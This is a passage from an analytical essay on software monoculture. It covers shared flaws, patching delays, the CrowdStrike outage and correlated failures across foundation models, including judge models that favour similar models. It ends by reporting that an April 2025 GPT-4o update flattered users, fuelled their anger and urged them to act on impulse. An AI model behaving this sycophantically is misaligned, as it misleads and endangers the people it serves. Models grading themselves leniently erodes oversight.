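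One flaw could have exposed the secrets of both systems at a company that ran Apache on Linux and nginx on FreeBSD. The company might have considered the two systems separate, and the 50 percent cap would have allowed this setup. Randomising the memory layout would not have prevented the exposure, because the attacker did not need to know any addresses.

The studies of shared vulnerabilities could easily miss such a flaw. Han and colleagues put flaws in programming languages and libraries in a separate category and left them out of their count of flaws that substitutes shared. Garcia and colleagues used only entries that the database filed under operating systems. Both studies' results are still good evidence that unrelated makers seldom write the same flaw into their own code, but they are weaker evidence about finished products, which also contain code from elsewhere.

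There were already signs of this in the 2007 data. Of the 410 application flaws that affected more than one product, 381 affected products that did different jobs. Somebody choosing two browsers for safety could ignore these flaws, but they would matter to a government worried about many kinds of software failing at once.

Later that April, Geer published an essay called *Heartbleed as Metaphor* on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. He wrote that the monoculture question no longer centred on Windows. He was now more worried about small devices and their chips, which were spreading into everything from vehicles to industrial equipment. The devices carry many brand names but often contain the same parts, and their owners seldom monitor or patch them. He blamed common-mode failure on dependence that people had underestimated.

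Geer's new position resembled Microsoft's old one. Lipner and Schmidt had made the same point about shared components more than a decade earlier, though they were denying that Windows was a special danger and Geer was arguing that the danger had spread. In either case, the point counts against a remedy based on brands or market shares, because a buyer who wants systems to fail separately has to know what is inside them.

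Some developers responded to Heartbleed by creating alternatives to OpenSSL. The OpenBSD project started LibreSSL within weeks, and Google announced BoringSSL in June. But both began as copies of OpenSSL's code, so all three could share an old flaw that nobody had noticed yet.

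## Whether uniform updating lowers the risk

When many computers run the same code, one patch can repair them all. Microsoft's Lipner and Schmidt thought that users could install it the next day. A shared flaw would be a brief problem, however, only if patches reached most machines before attackers did and the maker's updates did no harm.

### Slammer, WannaCry and the half-life of a flaw

A computer is at risk from the day somebody has a working exploit until its owner installs the patch. Uniformity can shorten this period once the maker knows about the flaw, because the maker has to write only one patch and can send it to everyone in the same way. It doesn't shorten the time before that, when attackers know about the flaw and the maker does not.

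A patch can also help attackers. They can compare the new version of a program with the old one to see which instructions the maker changed, and from that work out the flaw. They can then attack every computer that still lacks the patch.

At the USENIX debate in 2004, Geer pointed out that every global outbreak so far had used a flaw that was already public. Slammer struck six months after Microsoft released the patch, and Microsoft itself still had unpatched servers. Geer explained such delays with a finding from Qualys, a company that scans its customers' computers for vulnerabilities. Qualys found that patching has a half-life, meaning that owners patch half of the remaining computers in each period of a fixed length, so Geer said that constant effort never finishes the job.

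If the half-life is *h* days, the share of computers still unpatched after *t* days is 2^(−*t*/*h*). The table applies this to three worms, assuming a half-life of 30 days.

| Worm | Days from patch to outbreak | Share still unpatched |
|---|---|---|
| Blaster (2003) | 26 | 55% |
| WannaCry (2017) | 59 | 26% |
| Slammer (2003) | about 180 | 1.6% |

The 30-day half-life is only an illustration. Slammer's was probably longer, since many people did not know that another program had installed Microsoft's database on their computer. But even at the 30-day pace, about 78,000 of five million vulnerable copies would remain after six months, roughly the number that Slammer infected.

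Patching can stop a worm without reaching every machine. Geer compared it to vaccination, which protects even the unvaccinated once enough other people are immune. Suppose each infected computer would infect ten others without the patch. The worm dies out once owners have patched more than 90 percent of computers, because each infected machine then infects fewer than one other on average. If the number of unpatched computers halves every 30 days, that takes about 100 days. Geer asked whether internet providers should be required to demand proof of patching before letting customers connect, much as schools demand proof of vaccination.

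WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded payment to unlock them, broke out on 12 May 2017. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The worm used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published on 14 April. Geer had guessed in 2004 that national laboratories kept such exploits, and in this case he was right. While the exploit was secret, no one running an affected version of Windows could patch against it.

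Microsoft issued the patch on 14 March, so owners of supported versions had 59 days to install it before the outbreak. Microsoft had ended general support for Windows XP in 2014, and it released a public patch for that version only after the outbreak began. A maker can therefore fix a uniform population of machines quickly only while it is willing to keep issuing patches.

### Patching since updates became automatic

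In October 2003, weeks after *CyberInsecurity* appeared, Microsoft began issuing most of its patches once a month. The following year it began encouraging Windows XP home users to install updates automatically, and Windows 10 later made this standard on home computers. Automatic updates addressed many of Geer and colleagues' concerns about unskilled owners.

Companies are slower to install updates because they want to check that a patch will not break the programs they depend on. Lipner and Schmidt had hoped for installation within a day, but Windows Forum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026) reports Microsoft's finding that fewer than half of a sample of company devices had installed an update two weeks after its release.

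Qualys now publishes figures for flaws that the US government lists as already under attack. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35 percent of instances (one flaw on one machine) were still open four weeks after the flaw joined the list in 2025, compared with 27 percent in 2024. On Geer's curve, the half-life rose from 14.8 days to 18.5. But the curve no longer fits well, because about 9 percent of instances stay open with no repair expected, while a steady half-life of 18.5 days would leave only about 3 percent open after three months.

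Qualys attributes the slowdown to volume. The number of instances it tracked grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, though some of that growth may come from scanning more machines. The company sells automated repair, so it benefits from the conclusion that people cannot keep up. Verizon's annual study of data breaches, to which Qualys contributed, also found that repair had slowed. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the listed flaws, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and that the median repair time rose from 32 days to 43. Qualys's median is nine days, probably because it counts each machine separately, while Verizon counts a flaw as fixed only when it is gone from every machine.

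Chris Wysopal, who had explained @stake's objections to the 2003 report, told CPO Magazine that organisations are "still simply not fixing flaws fast enough".

Attackers have sped up much more. According to Google's estimates, reported in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the first known attack on a flaw came an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018, one day before it in 2024 and seven days before it in 2025.

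The negative average is less discouraging than it sounds, because it covers only exploited flaws, and a few that attackers used months before the patch can pull it below zero. According to Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, attackers exploited 0.8 percent of newly disclosed flaws in 2025, though that was up from less than 0.1 percent in 2022. Exploits began only 32 percent of the intrusions that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), so perfect patching would not have prevented most of the others.

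Even when attacks begin before a patch is released, the patch can limit how many people they reach. An attacker with a secret exploit has a reason to use it sparingly, since each use might reveal it. Once the patch is public, other attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack computers that haven't installed it.

The attacks of July 2025 on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, followed this pattern. Microsoft patched the original flaws on 8 July, but attackers got around the fix, and Microsoft released more complete patches later that month. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups attacked before those patches and three more afterwards, and that one group used the flaws to install ransomware. Some intruders also stole cryptographic keys from the servers, which let them return after the owner installed the patch.

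The attacks worked only on SharePoint servers that customers ran themselves. SharePoint Online, which Microsoft runs, was not vulnerable. An online service is the extreme form of uniform updating, because the operator can repair it for everyone at once without customers having to install anything.

### AI in the race

During 2026, AI began to find flaws in Microsoft's products in unprecedented numbers. The figures for 2025 predate this change. Verizon's data end in October 2025, and Kutscher did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

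| Month in 2026 | Flaws that Microsoft fixed |
|---|---|
| March | 84 |
| June | 208 |
| July | 570 |
| August | about 620 |
| September | about 972 |
| October | 1,413 |
| November | 1,094 |

The first two counts come from Petri's *Microsoft’s March 2026 Patch Tuesday Updates Fix 8 Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026) and *Microsoft June 2026 Patch Tuesday Updates* (2026). In *Microsoft's Patching* (2026), Schneier cites the next three and calls them a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. He expects the counts to keep rising for a while, then fall as AI runs out of flaws to find. November's total was lower than the October record that Kovacs reported in *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (2026), but one month's drop is not enough to confirm Schneier's prediction.

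*Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (Otto, 2026) reports that attackers were using only one of the 1,094 flaws when the patches came out. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports vulnerabilities, warned in the article against taking this to mean fewer attacks. He thinks AI is better at working backwards from a patch than at finding and exploiting flaws in closed-source software.

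If Childs is right, AI is moving the danger from the months before a patch to the hours after it. Schneier likewise writes that the time available for patching has shrunk to "immediately". The shorter window strengthens the case for uniform, automatic updating, which is the only practical way to repair most of a large population of systems within hours. Companies that take weeks to patch would be more exposed. One reader, Frank Rietta, disputed Schneier's view that defenders were the winners, because in his experience even a week would be very fast for a team of developers.

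Larger releases are also riskier to install. If each fix has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking something important, a release with 84 fixes has a 0.8 percent chance of doing so, and one with 1,094 fixes has a chance of about 10 percent. This gives companies more reason to test updates, although they now have less time to do it.

In response, Adobe now releases patches twice a month, according to Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026). Microsoft (2026) tells customers to patch faster, but to set priorities by exposure and likely harm rather than by the number of flaws. It also recommends dividing up networks and connecting fewer systems to the internet, which work even before a patch exists.

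AI may also give an advantage to software makers with large staffs. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes how a flood of flaw reports has overwhelmed the people who check them and caused some reporting programmes to close, including the one for cURL, a free tool for transferring data. Microsoft can fix a thousand flaws in a month, which a handful of volunteers cannot do. If AI does favour large makers, buying a less common product for the sake of diversity may increasingly mean buying one whose known flaws go unfixed for longer.

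### How one file stopped 8.5 million computers

Security companies have a reason to send updates to every customer as fast as they can, because they are racing attackers. CrowdStrike did this on 19 July 2024, and its update caused more damage than most attacks.

CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors a computer for signs of an intruder. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, where it can monitor almost everything but a mistake can crash the machine. Between updates to the program itself, CrowdStrike sends small files that describe suspicious behaviour, so that Falcon can recognise new methods of attack without new code.

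CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to February 2024, when version 7.11 of Falcon added a new kind of description with 21 fields but supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed because the 21st field in every test and in the first files contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon never needed the missing value.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a file whose 21st field required a real comparison. An automatic checker approved the file because it was also built to handle 21 values. The next time Windows notified Falcon of communication between programs, Falcon tried to read the 21st value, went past the end of its list into other memory, and crashed the computer. The mistake resembles Heartbleed, which also came from an unchecked length.

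CrowdStrike had not tried the file on a small group of customers first. The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering* notes that the company had relied on the checker instead. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it, but by then it had reached customers around the world.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The share was small because a computer could crash only if it ran Falcon version 7.11 or later and was online during those 78 minutes, conditions that CrowdStrike gave in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2024). Macs and Linux machines with Falcon kept working, according to Intelligent CIO APAC's *CrowdStrike releases preliminary Post Incident Review into global Microsoft outage*.

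Most of the computers that crashed belonged to organisations that many people depend on. Prospect's *When monoculture leads to monofailure* (2024) reports that almost 60 percent of the 500 largest American companies used CrowdStrike. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and emergency phone lines failed in several US states. Slammer had also caused widespread disruption by infecting a tiny share of the world's computers, but CrowdStrike's file crashed more than a hundred times as many.

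Recovery was slow because Falcon starts early when Windows starts, so many computers crashed again before they could download a fix. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* describes the remedy as starting each machine in safe mode, which loads only the essentials, and deleting the file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* adds that staff had to do this by hand unless they could automate it. Computers with encrypted disks often needed a recovery key as well.

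Uniformity helped a little here because every machine had the same fault, so one set of instructions worked for all of them. By 29 July, the number of Windows computers connecting to CrowdStrike was about 99 percent of what it had been before the update, and the difference was within normal weekly variation.

Prospect blames the Falcon failure on a monoculture, which is accurate if the term refers to security software at large companies. Windows' market share had much less to do with it. The 50 percent cap in the 2003 report would have let a company run Falcon on all its Windows computers, but it would also have required other systems, and those would have kept running. A mixture of platforms is most useful in this kind of failure, because no attacker is looking for a way into the other systems.

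### One stolen key

Central control can also give an intruder access to many customers at once. In 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary, in Exchange Online, the email service Microsoft runs for its customers. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, reported on the breach in 2024.

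When somebody logs in to a service like this, Microsoft issues a digital pass and signs it with a secret key. The email service then checks the signature instead of asking for the password again. The hackers had obtained one of these keys, so they could make a valid pass for any user. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a further flaw made it work for company and government accounts too. The board counted 22 organisations and more than 500 people among the victims.

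Customers could not have prevented this intrusion by patching. The board found that the key dated from 2016 and that Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys in 2021, after the replacement procedure contributed to a large outage. By trying to avoid another outage, the company left itself open to a different central failure. SecurityWeek's *Google Cites ‘Monoculture’ Risks in Response to CSRB Report on Microsoft* quotes the board's conclusion that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred".

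Google responded to the report by warning governments against using the "same vendor for operating systems, email, office software, and security tooling". It said that a single breach could undermine a whole ecosystem, and it recommended buying from several companies and requiring open standards. Geer and his co-authors made similar proposals in 2003. Like CCIA at that time, Google had a commercial interest, since it sells competing email, office and cloud services.

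Google's argument is still partly right. If a government divides its departments between two email providers, one stolen key exposes only some of them. A government that moved everything to Google would depend on Google's keys instead. Halvar Flake's objection to diversity also applies, because a spy who would accept any department's secrets has two companies to try. Google's argument is stronger for security tools. If a customer's only tools for detecting intruders come from the company that was broken into, the customer may not learn of the break-in.

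Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft appointed a new security chief, pledged to put security ahead of other features, and promised to repair its cloud services faster and take better care of its signing keys. These measures should make a theft less likely, but they do not reduce the number of customers that a stolen key could expose.

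### How fast an update should spread

Waiting to install an update gives others time to discover its faults, but it also gives attackers time to exploit the flaw the update fixes. A staged release is a compromise in which the maker sends the update to a small group, watches for trouble, and then sends it to larger groups. CrowdStrike now does this and lets customers choose when and where they receive its files.

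If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1 percent of the computers that crashed, it would have disabled about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. The crashes came so quickly that waiting an hour would probably have revealed the problem. Preventing that much damage is worth leaving the other computers exposed to attack for an extra hour or two. The delay may become more dangerous, since Heelan's experiment showed that AI can write a difficult exploit in about three hours, but it is far shorter than the two weeks or more that many companies take to update. Those companies are in effect running their own staged release with everyone else as the test group, which works only as long as others update first.

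Quick rollback helps if it still works on a computer that will not start. CrowdStrike withdrew its file in 78 minutes, but that did nothing for machines that had already crashed. Many Android phones avoid this problem by keeping the previous version of the system and returning to it if the new one fails to start. Microsoft has added Quick Machine Recovery, which lets a Windows computer that cannot start look for a repair online. Petri reports that Microsoft switched it on by default for eligible computers in March 2026. It cannot help when the network or Microsoft's service is down, so an organisation also needs repair tools and recovery keys that it can reach offline, even if its own servers have crashed.

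With these precautions, a uniform population is probably safer than a mixed one against attacks on flaws the maker has already patched, because each additional platform brings more updates to test and install. The critics were right about that, but they assumed owners would install patches much faster than companies do even now. Uniformity doesn't have this advantage against flaws that have no patch, and it can be a disadvantage if an update reaches every machine before anyone has seen it run.

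Staged release offers little protection against a deliberate attack through the software's maker. In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russia hid a back door in updates from SolarWinds, whose software manages company networks. The back door stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, so a test group watching for crashes for several days would have seen nothing wrong.

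## Whether foundation models fail together

Many products share the same foundation model, just as Apache and nginx shared OpenSSL when Heartbleed exposed them both. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) points out that this sharing is part of the business, because a foundation model costs so much to train that its maker needs many customers to recover the money.

Bommasani and colleagues saw signs of concentration in 2022. Developers had downloaded BERT, an early language model from Google, 24 million times in a month, and hundreds of products ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. Use is far larger now. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put its users at 1.2 billion a week, and Alphabet announced in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion users a month. These totals overlap and are not market shares, but with two services that large, neither seems to hold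 the position Windows did in 2003. Businesses spread their work more widely, and Chen (2026) writes in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that they use hundreds of models from dozens of providers. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic through OpenRouter, found that the service's customers used different makers' models for different kinds of work.

A fault in a model may appear in every product that uses it. The danger to society depends largely on whether rival models fail on the same cases.

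### Harm without an attack

Economists and computer scientists applied the monoculture argument to hiring and lending. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They borrow the comparison from farming and computer security, but the harm they describe can occur without a pest, worm or accident.

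In one model of monoculture, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a ranking from a single vendor, whose algorithm is more accurate than either firm's own judgement. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If they rank separately, the second firm often gets its own first choice, and the two rankings are less likely to contain the same mistake.

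Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on ranking errors, there is always some level of accuracy at which two firms would both use a shared algorithm even though both would be better off on average if neither did. At that level, the algorithm is better than the firms' own rankings, and each firm does best to use it whatever the other does.

The loss can be tiny. Suppose three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 points, and mistakes follow the Mallows model, a standard formula in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. Each firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm's ranking does so 60 percent of the time. Both firms will use the algorithm, and their two hires will be worth 4.47 points in total on average, compared with 4.48 if each firm had used its own ranking.

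Raghavan has since become more relaxed about the problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan conclude that the common objections to monoculture fail and that the better ones are not decisive. They warn against condemning it based on a quick analogy with agriculture. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in another model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. Neither result has much bearing on outages or attacks, the main worry in 2003.

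Bommasani and colleagues focused on the people being judged and measured how often every decision-maker fails the same person. They divided that rate by the rate expected by chance. If two banks each wrongly refuse 10 percent of applicants at random, 1 percent should be refused by both. If 3 percent are, the ratio is 3.

The first experiments used simple models trained on credit and census data. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples of the data, even though the two groups were equally accurate.

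Sharing a foundation model had less predictable effects. In one test, models had to detect whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Models built on CLIP, a foundation model for images, failed on the same photographs less often than models trained from scratch. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that CLIP's much broader training kept the models built on it from learning the oddities of the celebrity photographs. In tests on text, failures were most alike when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. This most resembles how many companies now use a model, through its maker's service and without altering it.

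### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models agreed on 60 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced 33 percent. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, pairs agreed on 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

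Models agreed more when they came from the same company and when they were more accurate, and on the first leaderboard accuracy had the larger effect. Having the same maker added about 2 points to a pair's agreement, while raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation added between 5 and 6. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X, from the company Writer, stood out because they were both wrong on about 22 percent of the questions and gave the same wrong answer to nearly all of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

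They also had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs. Suppose 20 firms each interview a quarter of the applicants. If the firms picked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent would get no interview. If each firm instead picked the quarter rated highest by a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent would get none. Some of those people were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the gap is unjust.

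Kim and colleagues simulated a full labour market, in which each firm makes one hire, and found that monoculture had some good effects. When every firm used the same model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because a few people received many offers and could choose. Among the arrangements that used AI, firms did best when each used a recent model from a different developer. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the lost variety.

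*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a measure of similarity between models that adjusts for accuracy, because two very accurate models will agree most of the time just by both being right. CAPA is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). If two models each get 90 percent of four-option questions right, independent errors would make them agree on 81.3 percent. If they agree on 90 percent instead, they score 0.46, while independent models score 0. The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, so it also distinguishes a confident answer from a near tie.

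Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study models that grade other models' answers, now a common way to test AI. Nine models judged answers from 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the study adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a larger model from Meta 67 percent of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and Meta's model 51 percent.

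If a company uses a second foundation model to catch the first one's mistakes, the second will miss the mistakes that both make.

Better models may make the problem worse. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each with models from other developers in its group, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports the same pattern among AI agents in simulated financial markets, where two strong models from different companies were more alike than two weak models from one company. A rule like the 50 percent cap proposed in 2003 would count the two strong models as diverse. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing how models behave instead of counting their makers.

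Harmful inputs that work on one model often work on others too, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that this happens more often when the models are alike.

### Three models and a vote

Suppose three models each give the wrong answer in 10 percent of cases, and a company acts on the majority's answer to a yes-or-no question. If the models' errors are independent, the majority will be wrong in 2.8 percent of cases. Now suppose all three models fail together in 5 percent of cases. Each must then be wrong in about 5.3 percent of the remaining cases to reach 10 percent overall. If those other errors are independent, they make the majority wrong in about 0.8 percent of all cases, which brings the total to about 5.8 percent.

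| How the errors are related | Majority wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Common failure on 5% of cases | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% |

If the models all fail together in 5 percent of cases, a majority vote among nine would do little better than a vote among three, because the majority would still be wrong in those cases. An attacker could also look for the shared failures.

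Real panels of models resemble the middle row or are worse. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven makers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had given. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A panel of *k* members is equivalent to *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × correlation) independent votes under a standard formula, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes.

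The panel of nine judges was right 72 percent of the time, while a panel of nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94 percent of the time. The best single judge scored 71.8 percent, so the other eight added almost nothing. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in about one case in eleven. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, however, since a third of the examples were those that people disagreed on most.

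*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar result on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about pictures, and voting beat the best of them by less than half a point. Five of the 17 came from one family, and when they made the same mistake, they could outvote a model that had the right answer.

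Chen tested 67 models from 21 makers on 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent. No method of choosing among the models' answers can help when all of them are wrong. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3 percent of the problems, so pairs can look fairly independent even when the whole group shares a weakness. Seventeen problems is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. Stronger models released since the test in June 2026 may have solved some of the 17.

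These results are discouraging if the aim is for a panel of models to beat its best member, but the 2003 argument was about everything failing at once. Kohli's nine models were each wrong between 28 and 36 percent of the time, and all nine were wrong together on 5.1 percent of the examples. Models with independent errors would hardly ever all be wrong together, while nine identical models would be wrong together about six times as often as Kohli's were. Variety therefore still gives a good deal of protection to a society that can cope as long as some of its models are right.

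Voting also helped modestly with code. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. They threw out programs that failed a few basic checks, as Knight and Leveson did with their students' programs. About two-thirds of the pairs of remaining programs failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would explain, and the share was higher for extreme inputs, such as the largest number a program must handle. A vote among five programs raised reliability from 88 to 91 percent, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all five programs, the vote achieved about a quarter of the possible gain.

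Changing the model reduced shared failures the most, changing the programming language helped a little, and rewording the request hardly helped. But different models can still fail together. Ron and colleagues found that in 87 of 158 pairs of faulty programs by different coding agents, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways on code, whereas Kim and Goel found that stronger models were more alike on multiple-choice questions. The 12 models were mostly small or already old, which may be part of the reason. The form of the test may also matter, because a multiple-choice question gives every model the same tempting wrong answer, while a program can go wrong in many ways. If so, leaderboards exaggerate how similar models will be in open-ended work. Chen's results suggest the opposite, since the number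 of science questions that every model got wrong rose when the answer options were removed.

### Hard questions or shared habits

The most serious objection to these measurements, made by Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, is that models may fail together just because some questions are hard. Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard, and two unrelated models each get 5 percent of the easy questions and 45 percent of the hard ones wrong. Each is wrong on 25 percent overall, so multiplying their error rates predicts that both will be wrong on 6.25 percent of the questions. The true figure is 10.25 percent, because both models make most of their errors on the hard questions.

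Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the leaderboards Kim and colleagues had used, adding an estimate of each question's difficulty. They treated each wrong option as a separate item, so the estimate also accounted for especially tempting options. With this adjustment, most of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than expected.

They then showed why this result does not prove independence either. Researchers don't know in advance how hard a question is for a model, so they have to estimate it from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard, and the correlation will disappear from the results. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated, and their similarity appeared only when other companies' models were added for comparison. They also proved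 that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

Other studies found a much smaller role for difficulty. Kohli found that it accounted for at most about a third of the panel's shortfall, and Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. These findings are compatible with a larger role for difficulty, because Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and a question that is easy for people may still be hard for every model.

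Why models fail together matters to somebody deciding whether to pay for more variety. If they fail because the questions are hard, a differently built model of the same quality will fail too, and the money would be better spent on a more capable one. A model with different tendencies would help if the failures come from tendencies the models share. The cause makes no difference to somebody relying on a majority vote among the models, because the majority is wrong either way.

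### Why rivals' models resemble one another

Developers train their models on much of the same public text and code, and experiments by Bommasani and colleagues suggest that shared data alone can make models fail together. Developers also build and train their models in similar ways. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same basic architecture agreed more. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with ability among models given extra training to follow instructions, and they doubted that a different architecture would be enough to restore variety.

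Models may converge on the same mistakes partly because they are improving. Weak models make many mistakes that other models don't, and further training first removes the ones that are easiest to fix. This leaves a smaller set of mistakes that no developer's methods have yet removed, and competing models trained with the same methods will tend to share them.

Distillation connects models more directly. A developer sends many questions to an existing model and trains a new one on its answers, so the new model may acquire the old one's mistakes along with its skills. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and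 Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks that July. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

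If the accusation is right, a customer who buys one American and one Chinese model for variety may get some of the same mistakes from both, as with OpenSSL and its offshoots. None of the studies described here separates the effect of distillation from that of shared training data. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers to keep distillation out of their results, but this does not work if developers distil one another's models.

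### Flaws that a model writes into programs

Developers increasingly use models to write software, which gives the same flaws another way into products that seem unrelated. An early study found vulnerabilities in about 40 percent of the code that the assistant GitHub Copilot produced. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) cites that figure and attributes it to the insecure public code that models learn from.

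Different models tend to write code with the same kinds of flaws. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) listed the ten most common types of vulnerability in code from each of eight models. Together, the lists contained 11 distinct types, out of a possible 80.

*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that one model repeats its flaws from program to program. The researchers used two automatic scanners to find vulnerabilities in 1,050 programs written by six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus. Most of the programs were web applications such as online shops, blogs and internal business tools. The researchers then recorded which feature each vulnerability belonged to, such as logging in or uploading a file.

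When a model built the same feature in different programs, the same vulnerabilities recurred at rates between 31 and 51 percent, depending on the model. For account registration, the rate was 100 percent for four of the six models. Rewording the request left between 12 and 36 percent of the flaws in place. For every model, flaws in other kinds of application predicted those in a new program better than flaws in the same kind did. Kordonsky and colleagues infer that the flaws come from how the model writes code and have little to do with the program's purpose. Two scanners identified the flaws, and manual checks confirmed 82 percent of one's findings and 74 percent of the other's.

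A type of flaw that recurs across different programs is less dangerous than a single flaw in a widely used one. The Slammer worm could send the same 404 bytes to every victim, but an attacker may need different exploits for two shops whose login pages have the same kind of mistake. The need for separate exploits is becoming less of a protection as AI makes them easier to write.

Repair is harder, however. Heartbleed had a common patch, but when a model has written the same mistake into a thousand separate programs, each owner has to find and fix their own copy. Some owners will not know which model wrote their code. Correcting the model improves only the programs it writes afterwards.

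## One well-guarded AI model or several

A hosted model runs on computers that its maker owns or rents, and customers send it requests over the internet. As with any online service, the maker can correct it for everyone at once. Critics of the 2003 report wanted systems that experts could set up well and repair quickly, and hosted models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude come closer to that than Windows did. But a harmful change by the maker would also reach every customer at once.

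### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model agreed with them far too readily. It confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

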